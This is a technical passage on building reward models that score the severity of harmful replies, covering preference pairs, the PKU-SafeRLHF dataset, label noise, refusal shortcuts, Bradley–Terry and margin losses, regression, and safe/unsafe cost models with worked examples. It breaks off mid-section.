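A developer also needs to stop a few prompts from dominating the data. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of replies, so a prompt with 12 replies has 66 pairs, over four times as many as a prompt with six. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a rule that keeps at most four pairs per prompt, choosing those with the widest gaps and using no reply more than twice. For the barking dog, this rule would select R1–R6, R2–R6 and two pairs that match a safe reply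 with R4 or R5, so all four would compare a safe reply with an unsafe one. Taking one pair from each row of the table would also limit the number of pairs, and half of the six would compare two unsafe replies.

The overlap between pairs also affects testing. If R1–R6 is in the training set and R2–R6 is in the test set, the reward model has already learned to score R6 low and can get the test pair right for that reason alone. All the pairs from one prompt should therefore go into the same set, along with pairs from reworded versions of that prompt. Keeping reworded versions together matters for datasets like that of Ji and colleagues, who used a language model to add background details to existing prompts.

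### Comparing replies to different prompts

Pairs in which both replies answer the same prompt cannot put replies to different prompts on a common scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that a reward model can shift all its scores for one prompt by the same amount without changing any predicted choice. R3 could score 3 while an equally mild insult in answer to another prompt scores −5, and this would not count as an error in training.

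Because grades apply to single replies, a developer can pair R3 with a grade 3 reply to an unrelated prompt without any extra labeling. *Universal Preference-Score-based Pairwise Speech Quality Assessment* (2025) does this with recorded speech, building pairs from existing quality ratings, some with matching spoken content and some with different content.

The method works for harm only if a grade means the same thing for every topic. In Ji and colleagues' guidelines, a fight between two people counts as minor harm, and a business facing a lawsuit over unlicensed software counts as moderate harm. A pair built from those grades would teach the reward model that encouraging a fist fight is safer than encouraging software piracy at work, which few people would agree with.

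The reward model may also learn to score the prompt instead of the reply. If most replies to questions about weapons have high harm grades, the model can do well on pairs from different prompts by giving every such reply a low score, even a careful refusal. These pairs should therefore include plenty of safe replies to dangerous prompts and some harmful replies to innocent ones.

### How PKU-SafeRLHF was built

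*PKU-SafeRLHF* contains both grades and direct comparisons. Ji and colleagues labelled 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, from 44,600 prompts, for severity and for 19 categories of harm. The dataset also has 166,800 preference pairs, which include separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness as well as single overall preferences.

Language models wrote most of the prompts. For each category, Ji and colleagues gave a model safety guidelines and examples, and asked it for three prompts of rising severity. Three small models from the Llama family wrote the replies. For each prompt, the researchers generated one reply, then ten candidates for the second. They kept the three candidates whose text was least similar to the first reply, removed any that were garbled, and picked one of the rest at random. The replies in each pair therefore differ in wording, but not necessarily in how harmful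 they are.

Raters choose a severity level by asking how far the harm reaches and who would have to deal with it:

| Level | Impact | Who has to respond | Example: privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social impact, with no law broken | The people affected | Accidentally revealing a friend's contact details |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death, and possibly a breach of the law | Government or professional agencies | Disclosing someone's health or financial records |
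| Severe | Large-scale casualties, economic losses or environmental damage, usually affecting groups | National or international bodies | Leaking millions of sensitive personal records |

Some categories do not use the whole scale. Copyright has no severe level and human trafficking has no minor one, so two unsafe replies about either topic can differ by at most one grade.

GPT-4 first assigns a label and explains it, and one of the project's 28 raters then accepts or changes the label. Next, the raters compare two replies while seeing these labels. GPT-4 checks 20% of each batch, and the batch goes back for relabeling if fewer than 80% of the checked items pass. Human inspectors then check 10% and require 85% to pass, and the researchers do a final spot check.

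GPT-4 agreed with the raters 82.3% of the time, and different groups of people on the project agreed with one another 83.8% to 88.2% of the time. These figures probably make the labels look more reliable than they are, because raters who have just read GPT-4's reasoning are more likely to agree with it than raters who label from scratch.

The grades are also very unevenly distributed. Ji and colleagues report that 72.5% of the unsafe items are moderate, 13.5% minor and 14% severe. Two unsafe replies picked at random would therefore have the same grade 56% of the time (0.725² + 0.135² + 0.14²), compared with 33% if the three levels were equally common. Fewer than 4% of such pairs would contain one minor and one severe reply.

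About half of the items are unsafe. If replies were paired at random, only about 18% of the usable pairs would compare two unsafe replies, against 38% in the barking dog example. The real share depends on how similar the replies to each prompt are, but most pairs would still compare a safe reply with an unsafe one, leaving few that provide evidence about severity.

Asking for prompts at three levels of severity did not prevent this imbalance. Direct comparisons help more, because over half of the pairs with two unsafe replies would contain two moderate ones, which grades cannot order. A developer could also split the moderate level in two.

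Newer models make the shortage of severe examples worse because they seldom write harmful replies. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, sent 1,250 prompts to GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 with content filters off. Although 854 of the prompts were harmful, human raters gave 1,109 replies a 0, 95 a 1, 39 a 2 and only 7 a 3. A developer who wants severe examples has to take them from weaker models or models without safety training, and a score trained on them may work less well on a modern chatbot's replies.

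### When the grades are wrong

Even careful guidelines can be inconsistent. Ji and colleagues show their raters a sample reply that urges a pupil to beat a classmate with an iron rod, and label it as minor harm. But their definition limits minor harm to acts that break no law, so a rater who followed it would choose moderate.

Suppose a rater gives the right grade 80% of the time, a grade one too high 10% of the time and one too low 10% of the time. If R4's true grade is one above R3's, the rater reverses their order only by grading R3 too high and R4 too low, which happens 1% of the time. Another 16% of the time, the two replies tie and don't produce a pair.

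Real ties cause more trouble. R4 and R5 both deserve a 2, but this rater gives them different grades 34% of the time, and which one counts as safer is random. If 56 of 100 pairs of unsafe replies are real ties and the other 44 are one grade apart, the rater's errors would turn 19 of the ties into usable pairs, while 37 of the others would remain usable. About a third of the usable pairs would then have an arbitrary label.

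Raters' errors may also lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the more consistent half of the annotators rated content 13.19 points more harmful than the less consistent half did on a scale from 0 to 100, or about 0.4 of a grade on a scale from 0 to 3. If a strict rater grades R3 and a lenient one grades R4, the two replies can easily tie. One rater should grade all the replies to a prompt so that strictness affects them equally.

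Language models make many errors when judging whether a reply is safe. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 grade their 1,250 replies for four kinds of harm, a total of 5,000 judgements. It flagged harm in 233 cases where people had found none, often because a reply discussed a dangerous subject to explain it. It missed 76 of the 146 cases where people had found harm, and it gave the wrong grade to 20 of the 70 it caught. Pairs built from these grades would often have one harmless reply labelled as more harmful than another.

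Some apparent errors are differences in policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system in which language models debate whether a reply violates a written policy. The system flagged a reply recommending cinnamon and raw egg for diabetes, although an existing dataset labels that reply safe. The reply's label, 0 or 1, depends on whether the policy covers false medical advice.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found a much larger disagreement. They had GPT-4o-mini label 43,452 pairs from *PKU-SafeRLHF*, and it labeled 82.2% of the safer replies unsafe. The original labels classify about half of all replies as safe, so the safer reply in a pair should be safe at least about half the time. GPT-4o-mini was therefore probably applying a stricter policy, unless these pairs were unusually harmful.

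Kumar and colleagues conclude that the dataset's preference labels are "effectively inverted", and they keep only pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply. The filter makes sense for their purpose of training a policy model to imitate the preferred replies. But calling the labels inverted is wrong, because one harmful reply can be safer than another. If the filter were used to train a safety score, it would discard every pair that compares a mildly harmful reply with a severely harmful one.

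### When the safe replies are all refusals

Safe replies to harmful prompts are often refusals, so a reward model can learn to recognise refusals without learning anything about harm. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, looked for this pattern in *WildGuardMix*, a widely used dataset for training guard models. Of its 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In another dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful.

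Guard models trained on these data rely too much on the wording of refusals, so they can overlook harmful content in a reply that also contains an apology. Feng and colleagues found the same weakness in other guard models, but it was much smaller in two models whose training data contain a wider range of safe replies, such as offers of other help and explanations of the danger. The models differ in other ways, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

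Pairs built from grades have the same flaw, because a refusal has grade 0 and wins every pair that isn't a tie. Suppose that all the safe replies are refusals and that 82% of the pairs contain one safe and one unsafe reply, as estimated for *PKU-SafeRLHF*. A reward model that only detects refusals would order all of those pairs correctly. If it ordered the rest at random, it would get about half of them right, for a total of 91%, without measuring severity.

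One remedy is to change what the refusals say. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal in a training set into a stock phrase and an explanation of why the request is harmful. Policy models trained on the explanations alone refused fewer harmless requests and stayed about as safe. The stock phrases had led models to react to alarming words instead of real danger. A reward model might benefit in the same way, though Kim and Kim did not test one.

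Another remedy is to include some pairs in which the refusal is labelled as worse. For its language model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA added pairs in which a harmless prompt gets a helpful reply and a needless refusal, and labelled the helpful reply as better. This helps keep the score from simply detecting refusals, but it also mixes helpfulness into the score, which would then rank a harmless refusal below other harmless replies.

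To make the score measure only harm, a developer can collect safe, helpful replies like R1 and keep the pairs in which they tie with refusals. The data should also include replies that first decline but then give harmful details, with grades that reflect those details. Pairs of two unsafe replies matter most here, since a refusal detector can do no better than chance on them.

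## Fitting the ranking

Training on pairs of replies produces a model that can score a single reply. The method takes only a few lines of mathematics and usually puts replies in a sensible order. The distances between scores are less reliable, and any information about severity would have to be in those distances.

### One training step

A reward model begins as an ordinary language model, which reads text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The developer replaces the layer that predicts tokens with one that returns a single number. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) calculate this number from the network's internal representation of the reply's last token, by which point the network has read the whole prompt and reply.

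The training program then repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on the prompt and the safer reply to get s_safer.
2. Run the same network on the prompt and the other reply to get s_other.
3. Calculate the loss, a number that is high when the two scores fit the label badly.
4. Change the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the rater's choice:

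**Loss = −log σ(s_safer − s_other)**

Suppose the pair is R3, the insult, and R4, the call for harassment. If R3's score is 2 higher than R4's, the predicted probability of the correct label is 0.881 and the loss is 0.127. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.693. If R3's score is 1 lower, the loss is 1.313.

The gradient shows how much each score should move. For the safer reply it is:

**Gradient = −(1 − σ(s_safer − s_other))**

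The gradient for the other reply has the same size and the opposite sign, so each step raises the safer reply's score and lowers the other's. The size of the gradient is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong ranking. It is 0.731 when the safer reply trails by 1, 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.119 when the safer reply leads by 2 and only 0.007 when it leads by 5. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model gets wrong or barely right.

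All replies pass through the same weights, so a step that raises R3 also moves the scores of similar replies to other prompts. The method depends on this because a reply in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. That is far too little data to estimate a separate score for every reply, so the network has to generalise from one text to another. Sun and colleagues contrast reward models with a public ranking of chatbots, in which 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 each.

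### No fixed zero

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes neither the loss nor the gradients. Training therefore gives a score of zero no special meaning.

On one benchmark, the best model that Wang and colleagues trained gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65. A reply with a score of −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a system that blocks unsafe replies needs an extra calibration step to convert such scores into probabilities. Another remedy is to also train the model on safe/unsafe labels.

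Same-prompt pairs also allow scores to shift by a different amount for each prompt. A network tends to give similar texts similar scores, so equally mild insults in reply to prompts about a barking dog and a noisy party will probably score about the same. But this is a by-product of how networks generalise, and it weakens as the prompts become less alike.

### What sets the size of the gaps

The spacing of the scores is a subtler problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one reply, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) sets out. If 76% of raters call reply A safer than reply B, the gap should be ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15. Training on the individual votes leads towards this value, because the minority's votes make wider gaps costly:

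| Score gap | Loss if every rater picks A | Average loss if 76% pick A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1.15 | 0.274 | 0.551 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.607 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.769 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.207 |

When the vote is split, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.15 and rises beyond it. The loss for a unanimous vote keeps falling toward zero as the gap widens, but never reaches it.

Labels derived from severity grades always favor the same reply in a pair. R3 has a lower grade than R4, so it is labeled safer every time the two are compared. R4 is likewise always labeled safer than R6, so the labels don't show which pair should have the wider gap in scores.

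Suppose all six replies about the dog start with a score of 0, and the program adjusts the scores directly, using the 13 pairs whose replies have different grades. In the first step, the program adds 0.5 to the safer reply in each pair and subtracts 0.5 from the other. R1 and R2 each win four comparisons and rise to 2. R3 wins three and loses two, so it rises to 0.5. R4 and R5 each win one and lose three, so they fall to −1. R6 loses all five and falls to −2.5.

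Each grade is now 1.5 points below the one before. This spacing reflects the number of comparisons rather than the severity of the harms. If the data contained five insulting replies like R3 instead of one, and people's judgments of the harms stayed the same, the same step would put the insults 3.5 points below the good advice and the harassment 3.5 points below the insults. The attack would still be only 1.5 points below the harassment.

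Later steps change these distances, but the labels still set no target for them. The distances stop growing because of regularisation (any technique that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely) and because training ends. Wang and colleagues trained their ranking models on the data only once, because a second pass led to overfitting and a drastically higher loss on held-out pairs. Stopping early is sensible, but it makes the distances depend partly on when training stopped.

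### When the gaps are meaningful

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the longer version of their paper, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) work out when the scores can recover real differences. They assume that every reply has a true score, that each rater judges it with some personal bias, and that the rater picks the reply that seems better. If the difference between a rater's biases towards two replies has a standard logistic distribution, these assumptions give the Bradley–Terry formula. The unit of the score therefore depends on how much raters vary, not on an amount of harm.

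Sun and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons grows, a neural network trained with the ranking loss recovers the true differences between scores, though not their overall level. The proof requires the true score to vary smoothly with the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a prompt and reply inside a language model. It also requires that training come close to the lowest possible loss and that the comparisons not include too many pairs on which raters would be almost unanimous.

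Labels derived from grades don't meet the last condition, since no finite gap between scores gives a probability of exactly 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the spacing of scores trained on these labels.

Even with real votes, wide gaps are hard to measure. Moving a predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the gap by 0.04, while moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing replies whose scores are fairly close. This conflicts with the practice of keeping only pairs with a wide quality gap, which are easier to order but carry little information about how far apart the replies are. A developer who wants meaningful gaps should compare replies with neighbouring degrees of harm and keep every rater's vote rather than only the majority verdict.

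Some uses don't depend on the gaps between scores, so they don't need the Bradley–Terry model. Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers that looked at one reply at a time and predicted whether it had won its comparison. They used each model to choose the best of 500 replies. The classifiers did better when many labels were wrong, while the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% were.

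### Comparisons across prompts

If raters also compared replies to different prompts, each prompt's scores could no longer be shifted separately without affecting the fit. For example, if they compare some replies about the dog with replies about the noisy party, adding 5 to one group's scores changes the predicted choices and raises the loss. Only adding the same number to every score would still leave the predictions unchanged.

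Sun and colleagues prove that raters can label pairs of replies to different prompts more accurately than pairs that share a prompt. Their theorem assumes that the true scores of replies to each prompt are spread symmetrically around a single peak, with the same shape for every prompt. It also assumes that raters make fewer mistakes as the true gap between two replies widens, and that each further widening helps less. Under these assumptions, replies to different prompts differ more on average, so raters compare them at least as accurately.

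The effect could be large. In an example with normally distributed scores, raters label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the average score varied between prompts with three times the variance found within a prompt, the total variance would be four times the within-prompt variance, and raters would label 77.8% of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

The theorem assumes that comparing replies to different prompts is no harder than comparing replies to the same prompt when the true gap is the same. This is doubtful for harm. A rater weighing a fist fight against software piracy must read two prompts and compare two kinds of damage, and may be less accurate even if one is clearly worse.

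The experiments cannot settle this, because they used existing reward models as the raters. A reward model scores all replies on one scale, so comparing replies to unrelated prompts is no harder for it than comparing replies to the same prompt. With 40,000 labels, training on cross-prompt pairs worked better than training on same-prompt pairs, and the advantage was greatest when the replies to each prompt were of similar quality. Cross-prompt pairs were less necessary when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten replies to each prompt.

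The test was again to choose the best of 500 replies to one prompt. The result shows that cross-prompt pairs can improve the ranking within a prompt, but the test doesn't measure whether equally harmful replies to different prompts get the same score.

### Adding the size of the difference to the loss

Grades contain information that the standard loss discards. R3 and R6 are two grades apart and R3 and R4 only one, but both pairs enter training as "R3 is safer". A margin puts the difference back:

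**Loss = −log σ(s_safer − s_other − m)**

Here m is the margin, which a developer can set to the number of grades between the replies. If R3's score is 2 higher than R4's and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.313 instead of 0.127. If R3's score is 2 higher than R6's and the margin is 2, the loss is 0.693, the same as the standard loss for a tie. Training therefore pushes scores apart more strongly when the replies are further apart in grade. Touvron and colleagues tried margins from 0 to 3 for Llama 2, depending on how strongly the rater preferred one reply.

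Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by m instead of subtracting m from the gap. They compared the losses for several cases, where m is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better":

| Score gap | m | Standard loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.049 | 0.127 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.049 | 6.002 | 9.146 |

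They object to the high margin loss in the third case because the model has already ordered the two replies correctly, and a large update might spoil that prediction. This objection is fair if only the order matters. For a severity score, though, a gap of 1 between an insult and a deadly attack is too small, and the margin loss penalizes it. The scaled loss mostly trains the model harder to put very different replies in the right order.

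In their experiments, the standard and margin losses both reached 91.5% accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs, and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. On the safety part of the benchmark, the margin loss scored 94.6%, the scaled loss 93.2% and the standard loss 90.5%. These figures don't measure how well each loss captures severity, because the training data contained no unsafe content and the safety pairs compare refusing an unsafe request with complying, not a mild harm with a severe one.

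A margin also doesn't limit how large the gap between two scores can grow. With a margin of 1, the loss still falls if the gap between R3 and R4 grows from 5 to 10. Soft labels avoid this by treating a grade difference as if some raters had disagreed. If the developer sets the probability that R3 is safer than R4 to 0.75, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10 and rises on either side.

The target probabilities for different grade gaps have to be consistent with each other. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mentions an existing scheme that uses 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 for four strengths of preference. If a developer used the last three for gaps of one, two and three grades, two one-grade steps would add up to 2.20 in log-odds, but the target for a two-grade gap would be 1.73. Odds multiply along a chain, so a consistent set that starts at 0.75 has to continue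 with 0.90 and 0.96. Even then, the developer is assuming that every grade is the same distance from the next.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that all these schemes depend on numbers chosen by hand. Their model instead learns thresholds that divide the range of possible gaps into levels. If "safer" covers gaps from 1 to 3 and "much safer" covers gaps above 3, then for a gap of 2 the model gives "much safer" a probability of σ(2 − 3) = 0.27 and "safer" a probability of 0.46. A pair labelled "safer" therefore has a high loss if its gap is far too wide or too narrow, whereas the margin loss penalises only gaps that are too narrow.

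Their models predicted the strength of preference to within one level on about 85% of held-out pairs, which is a loose standard when there are only a few levels. They also prove that, without regularisation, scores and thresholds can grow together without limit if the model fits every training label. The data can therefore justify making one gap between scores wider than another, but the overall scale still needs an outside constraint such as regularisation.

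### Margins without raters

Collecting grades costs money, and many datasets record only which reply is safer. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LEGEND*, estimate a margin for each pair from a language model's internal representations. Their method has three stages:

1. They have a language model without safety training answer harmful questions, once harmfully and once with a template such as a refusal. They average the differences between the representations of the two kinds of answer. The result is a direction that runs from harmful to harmless.
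2. For each pair in the preference dataset, they measure how far apart the two replies are along this direction.
3. They sort the distances into ten equal-sized groups and assign margins from 0.1 to 1.

Across four reward models, these margins raised accuracy at picking the safer reply by an average of 2.05 points on one dataset and 2.34 points on the data from Dai and colleagues. With three more models included, the average gains were 1.28 and 1.63 points. The method took about 20 minutes per dataset. Another method, which trains three reward models and uses their average score gap as the margin, gave similar gains but took one to five hours.

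The evidence that the margins measure severity is weak. Three people sorted 100 pairs from each dataset into three sizes of difference, and LEGEND's margins matched their majority verdict for 47% of pairs in one dataset and 46% in the other. Always choosing the smallest size would have matched 50% and 59%. Some mismatch is expected, because the margins were split into equal-sized groups, which can't fit such uneven verdicts well, and because the people also had to consider relevance, clarity and tone.

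On the data from Dai and colleagues, the margins from this method and the rival method were practically unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.08, but both raised average accuracy by more than two points. If two conflicting measures of severity help equally, much of the benefit probably comes from something else, such as a change in how strongly each pair affects training.

The gain also depends on the number of groups. On the same data, it was 1.99 points with five groups, zero with seven and 2.34 with ten. Since the harmless answers in the first stage come from a refusal template, the direction may partly measure how much a reply resembles a refusal. An insult and a set of attack instructions could then both lie far from the harmless end.

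Margins that vary from pair to pair may be easier to justify when the labels are noisy. According to *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), a paper on role-play dialogue, ignoring how much the gap between replies varies can lead to overfitting on noisy data.

### Ranking a whole list

A listwise loss uses all the replies to a prompt at once. In *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking*, Du, Wei and colleagues (2025) pass a language model's internal representations of the prompt and several candidate replies through a small network with fewer than 5 million trainable parameters. Each reply's score is the similarity between the network's outputs for the reply and for the prompt. A softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and training moves these shares toward a target that gives the safe replies equal shares and the unsafe replies none.

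For the barking dog, R1 and R2 would each have a target of 0.5, and the other four replies a target of 0. An insult and a deadly attack would therefore count as equally bad. A developer could make the target reflect severity by giving R3 a small share, R4 and R5 smaller shares and R6 almost none, but would again have to choose the numbers.

The experiments of Du and colleagues don't test whether lists help, because each list contained only two candidates, one safe and one harmful. With two candidates, the listwise loss equals the pairwise loss up to a scaling factor. The ranker picked the safe reply 88% of the time on the benchmark HarmBench. A reward model based on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, did so 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

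The researchers had also filtered the replies by keyword, keeping safe ones with words such as "sorry" and harmful ones with words such as "sure", so a ranker could do well by recognising stock phrases. When the ranker chose among replies that the language models produced under attack, the share of safe choices on HarmBench rose only from 68% to 73%. Accuracy was 53% on a benchmark for social bias, where such phrases are less useful.

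Another drawback for a safety score is that the network reads all the candidates together, so a reply's score can change when the others do. This is acceptable for picking the safest of several replies but awkward for deciding whether to block a given reply.

### Predicting the grade directly

The most direct way to use severity grades is regression, which trains the network to predict each reply's grade. The usual loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the grade. If the model predicts 1.5 for R4, whose grade is 2, the loss is 0.25. Adding 5 to every score would raise this loss to 20.25, so regression fixes the level of the scores. It also fixes their spacing to match the grades, with every step the same size.

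A regression model that predicts ratings accurately also ranks replies well. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a small squared error guarantees accurate pairwise probabilities, provided that the true probabilities follow from differences in the ratings. But a model can rank every reply correctly and still predict the ratings poorly, for example by scoring each reply 5 points too high.

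Wang and colleagues made the fairest comparison of the two approaches. Three to five annotators rated each reply for helpfulness and other qualities on a five-point scale, then said which of two replies was better and by how much. The researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model separately on the ratings and on the preferences. The model trained by regression on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and the best ranking model trained from the same starting point scored 92.7%. The researchers chose their training settings by performance on the same benchmark, so the 0.3-point difference is not evidence that either approach is better.

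Preferences can capture differences that ratings miss. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases. A regression model learns to score such replies equally, while a ranking model can learn which is better. Severity grades should lose detail in the same way.

Training on ratings and then on preferences with the scaled loss raised the score to 93.7%, while the opposite order gave 92.2%. Replacing the collected preferences with pairs derived from the ratings gave 92.9%. Direct comparisons therefore seem to add information that ratings lack, at least for helpfulness.

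This sequence can destroy the original scale of the scores, a problem the benchmark doesn't measure. The regression model's scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where each number had a stated meaning. Training that model further on pairs, then exaggerating the resulting weight changes, produced the model whose scores ran from −33.5 to 2.65. A developer who needs both a fine ranking and a stable scale should keep the regression loss active while training on pairs, or give the network separate outputs for the ranking and the grade.

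*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes another way to combine them. Its model predicts a probability for each of several ratings instead of a single score, and is trained on pairs to make the better reply likely to have the higher rating. Labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" confine each reply to one part of the scale. Adding these labels changed average benchmark results by between −0.3 and 0.7 points, so fixing the scale hardly reduced ranking accuracy. Severity grades could be used in the same way. But within each part of the scale, training still pushes better replies towards the top and worse ones towards the bottom, so the distance between two replies of the same grade would still be a poor measure of how much their harm differs.

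## Separating safe from unsafe

Regression gives scores a fixed level, but it needs a grade for every reply. A plain safe/unsafe label is cheaper and can also fix the level, because safe replies belong on one side of a chosen number and unsafe replies on the other. That number is the zero point. Dai and colleagues built it into the training loss of their cost model, which still learns the order of replies from pairwise labels. (Touvron and colleagues also added a loss for safety labels when they trained Llama 2's safety reward model.)

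### The loss, term by term

A higher cost means a more harmful reply. Let C_more and C_less be the costs of the reply that raters ranked as more harmful and of the other reply, and let s be +1 for a reply they labelled unsafe and −1 for one they labelled safe. The loss for the pair is:

**Loss = −log σ(C_more − C_less) − log σ(s_more × C_more) − log σ(s_less × C_less)**

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to costs. The other two are the standard loss for a two-way classifier, which falls as an unsafe reply's cost rises above 0 or a safe reply's cost drops below 0.

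Take R1, the good advice about the barking dog, and R3, the insult. Suppose their costs are −1 and 1, and then add 5 to both:

| Term | Costs −1 and 1 | Costs 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking: R3 is more harmful than R1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Label: R3 is unsafe | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Label: R1 is safe | 0.31 | 4.02 |
| Total | 0.75 | 4.15 |

The ranking term doesn't change, since the gap is still 2. But R1 now has a cost of 4, which puts good advice well inside the unsafe range, so its label term rises steeply. Shifting all the scores up or down therefore now changes the loss.

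Dai and colleagues collected data and trained their models in three rounds. In the second and third rounds, they added a small penalty on the square of each cost. The penalty stops costs from growing without limit by pulling them towards 0, but never past it.

### An imaginary borderline reply

Dai and colleagues show that the label terms fit inside the Bradley–Terry model. They compare each reply with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. An unsafe reply with cost C should count as more harmful than the borderline reply, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives that outcome a probability of σ(C − 0), or σ(C). If the reply is safe, the borderline reply should count as more harmful, which has a probability of σ(0 − C), or σ(−C). These are the probabilities in the label terms. Nobody has to write the borderline reply, because the formula uses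 only its cost.

The borderline reply has a cost of 0 for every prompt, so it gives a common reference point to prompts whose replies no rater compared with each other. If the model were trained only on pairs, two equally mild insults in reply to different prompts could have costs of 3 and −5. The label term for the second adds 5.01 to the loss because that insult is labeled unsafe.

The link holds at only one point on the scale, 0, though. Costs of 0.5 and 8 are both on the correct side for an unsafe reply, so costs above 0 can still be more spread out on one prompt than on another. The labels also can't separate R3, the insult, from R6, the deadly attack. Both have s = +1, so if their costs are equal, the label terms push both up equally.

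Where the zero point falls depends on the labelling policy. A platform that tolerates insults would label R3 safe, and 0 would then fall between R3 and R4.

### What the labels add

To measure the effect of the labels, Dai and colleagues trained a second model on the first round of data with the ranking loss alone:

| Training data | Accuracy on preferences | Accuracy on safety labels |
|---|---|---|
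| Pairs alone | 69.5% | 55.4% |
| Pairs and labels | 74.47% | 95.62% |

An accuracy of 55.4% on safety labels is close to useless. Unsafe replies made up 51% of those in the first-round pairs, so calling every reply unsafe would do almost as well. Some of this failure is unavoidable, since pairs alone don't fix a zero point. But moving the cut-off would not have made the model accurate, because its scores for safe and unsafe replies overlapped so much that Dai and colleagues saw no workable threshold.

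The mix of pairs helps to explain the overlap:

| Round | Both safe | One safe, one unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.9% | 15.4% | 43.7% |
| 2 | 61.5% | 17.7% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 11.1% | 5.9% |

In the first round, 15.4% of pairs contained one safe and one unsafe reply. The share would have been about half if a reply's label had nothing to do with its prompt, so the replies to a given prompt tended to be all safe or all unsafe. Most of the variation in safety was therefore between prompts, and comparing replies to the same prompt gives no information about that variation.

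The labels also raised accuracy on preferences by 5 points, which Dai and colleagues attribute to fitting both kinds of data together. Much of this gain could come from the mixed pairs, which a good classifier automatically orders correctly. If the model trained on pairs alone ordered 69.5% of the mixed pairs correctly and the labels raised that to 95%, overall accuracy would rise by 0.154 × 25.5, or 3.9 points. The gain is therefore weak evidence that labels help a model decide which of two unsafe replies is worse.

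Accuracy on labels fell to 84.54% in the second round and was 85.88% in the third, while accuracy on preferences changed little, at 76.07% and 74.17%. The later replies were probably harder to classify because they came from policy models that had already been through safety training, and researchers had written some new prompts specifically to make those models give unsafe replies.

The cost model's 85.88% accuracy may be less impressive than it looks. By the third round, 88.5% of the replies in the collected pairs were safe. If the test pairs had the same mix, a model that called every reply safe would have been more accurate.

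### Can ranking push a safe reply over the line?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that this way of combining pairs and labels has a structural flaw. When all the replies to a prompt are safe, raters still have to call some more harmful than others, and each comparison raises a safe reply's cost. A set of k replies gives k(k−1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so ten replies give 45 comparisons and 10 labels. They conclude that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe reply's cost above 0, and that the problem worsens as the data grow.

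Pandit and colleagues support this with a small example. One safe reply has a fixed cost of −0.9, and raters always judge a second safe reply to be more harmful. They count k(k−1)/2 comparisons between the two replies and k labels for the second, then find the second reply's cost that minimises the loss. With k = 5, this cost is about 0.1, just inside the unsafe range.

This count doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues printed. Each reply in a set of k takes part in k − 1 comparisons, not k(k−1)/2. More importantly, the printed loss sums the label terms over pairs, so each comparison adds a label term for each of its two replies. A reply therefore has as many label terms as comparisons, however large k is.

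A short calculation shows what difference this makes. Take k safe replies to one prompt. Let b be the cost of the reply that raters judge most harmful, and hold the costs of the others fixed at a_j. The part of the loss that depends on b is:

**−Σⱼ log σ(b − a_j) − (k − 1) log σ(−b)**

At the lowest point, the upward push from the comparisons balances the downward push from the labels:

**Σⱼ σ(a_j − b) = (k − 1) σ(b)**

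The sum on the left has k − 1 terms. If b is the highest cost in the set, as the ranking requires, every a_j − b is negative and every term is less than 0.5. The average of those terms equals σ(b), so σ(b) is less than 0.5 and b is below 0. Adding more replies doesn't change this. Comparisons with unsafe replies only push b further down, unless raters contradict their own labels by ranking a safe reply as more harmful than an unsafe one.

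Counting each label only once removes the protection. Here are both cases for k = 5 with the other four replies at −0.9, along with the count from Pandit and colleagues:

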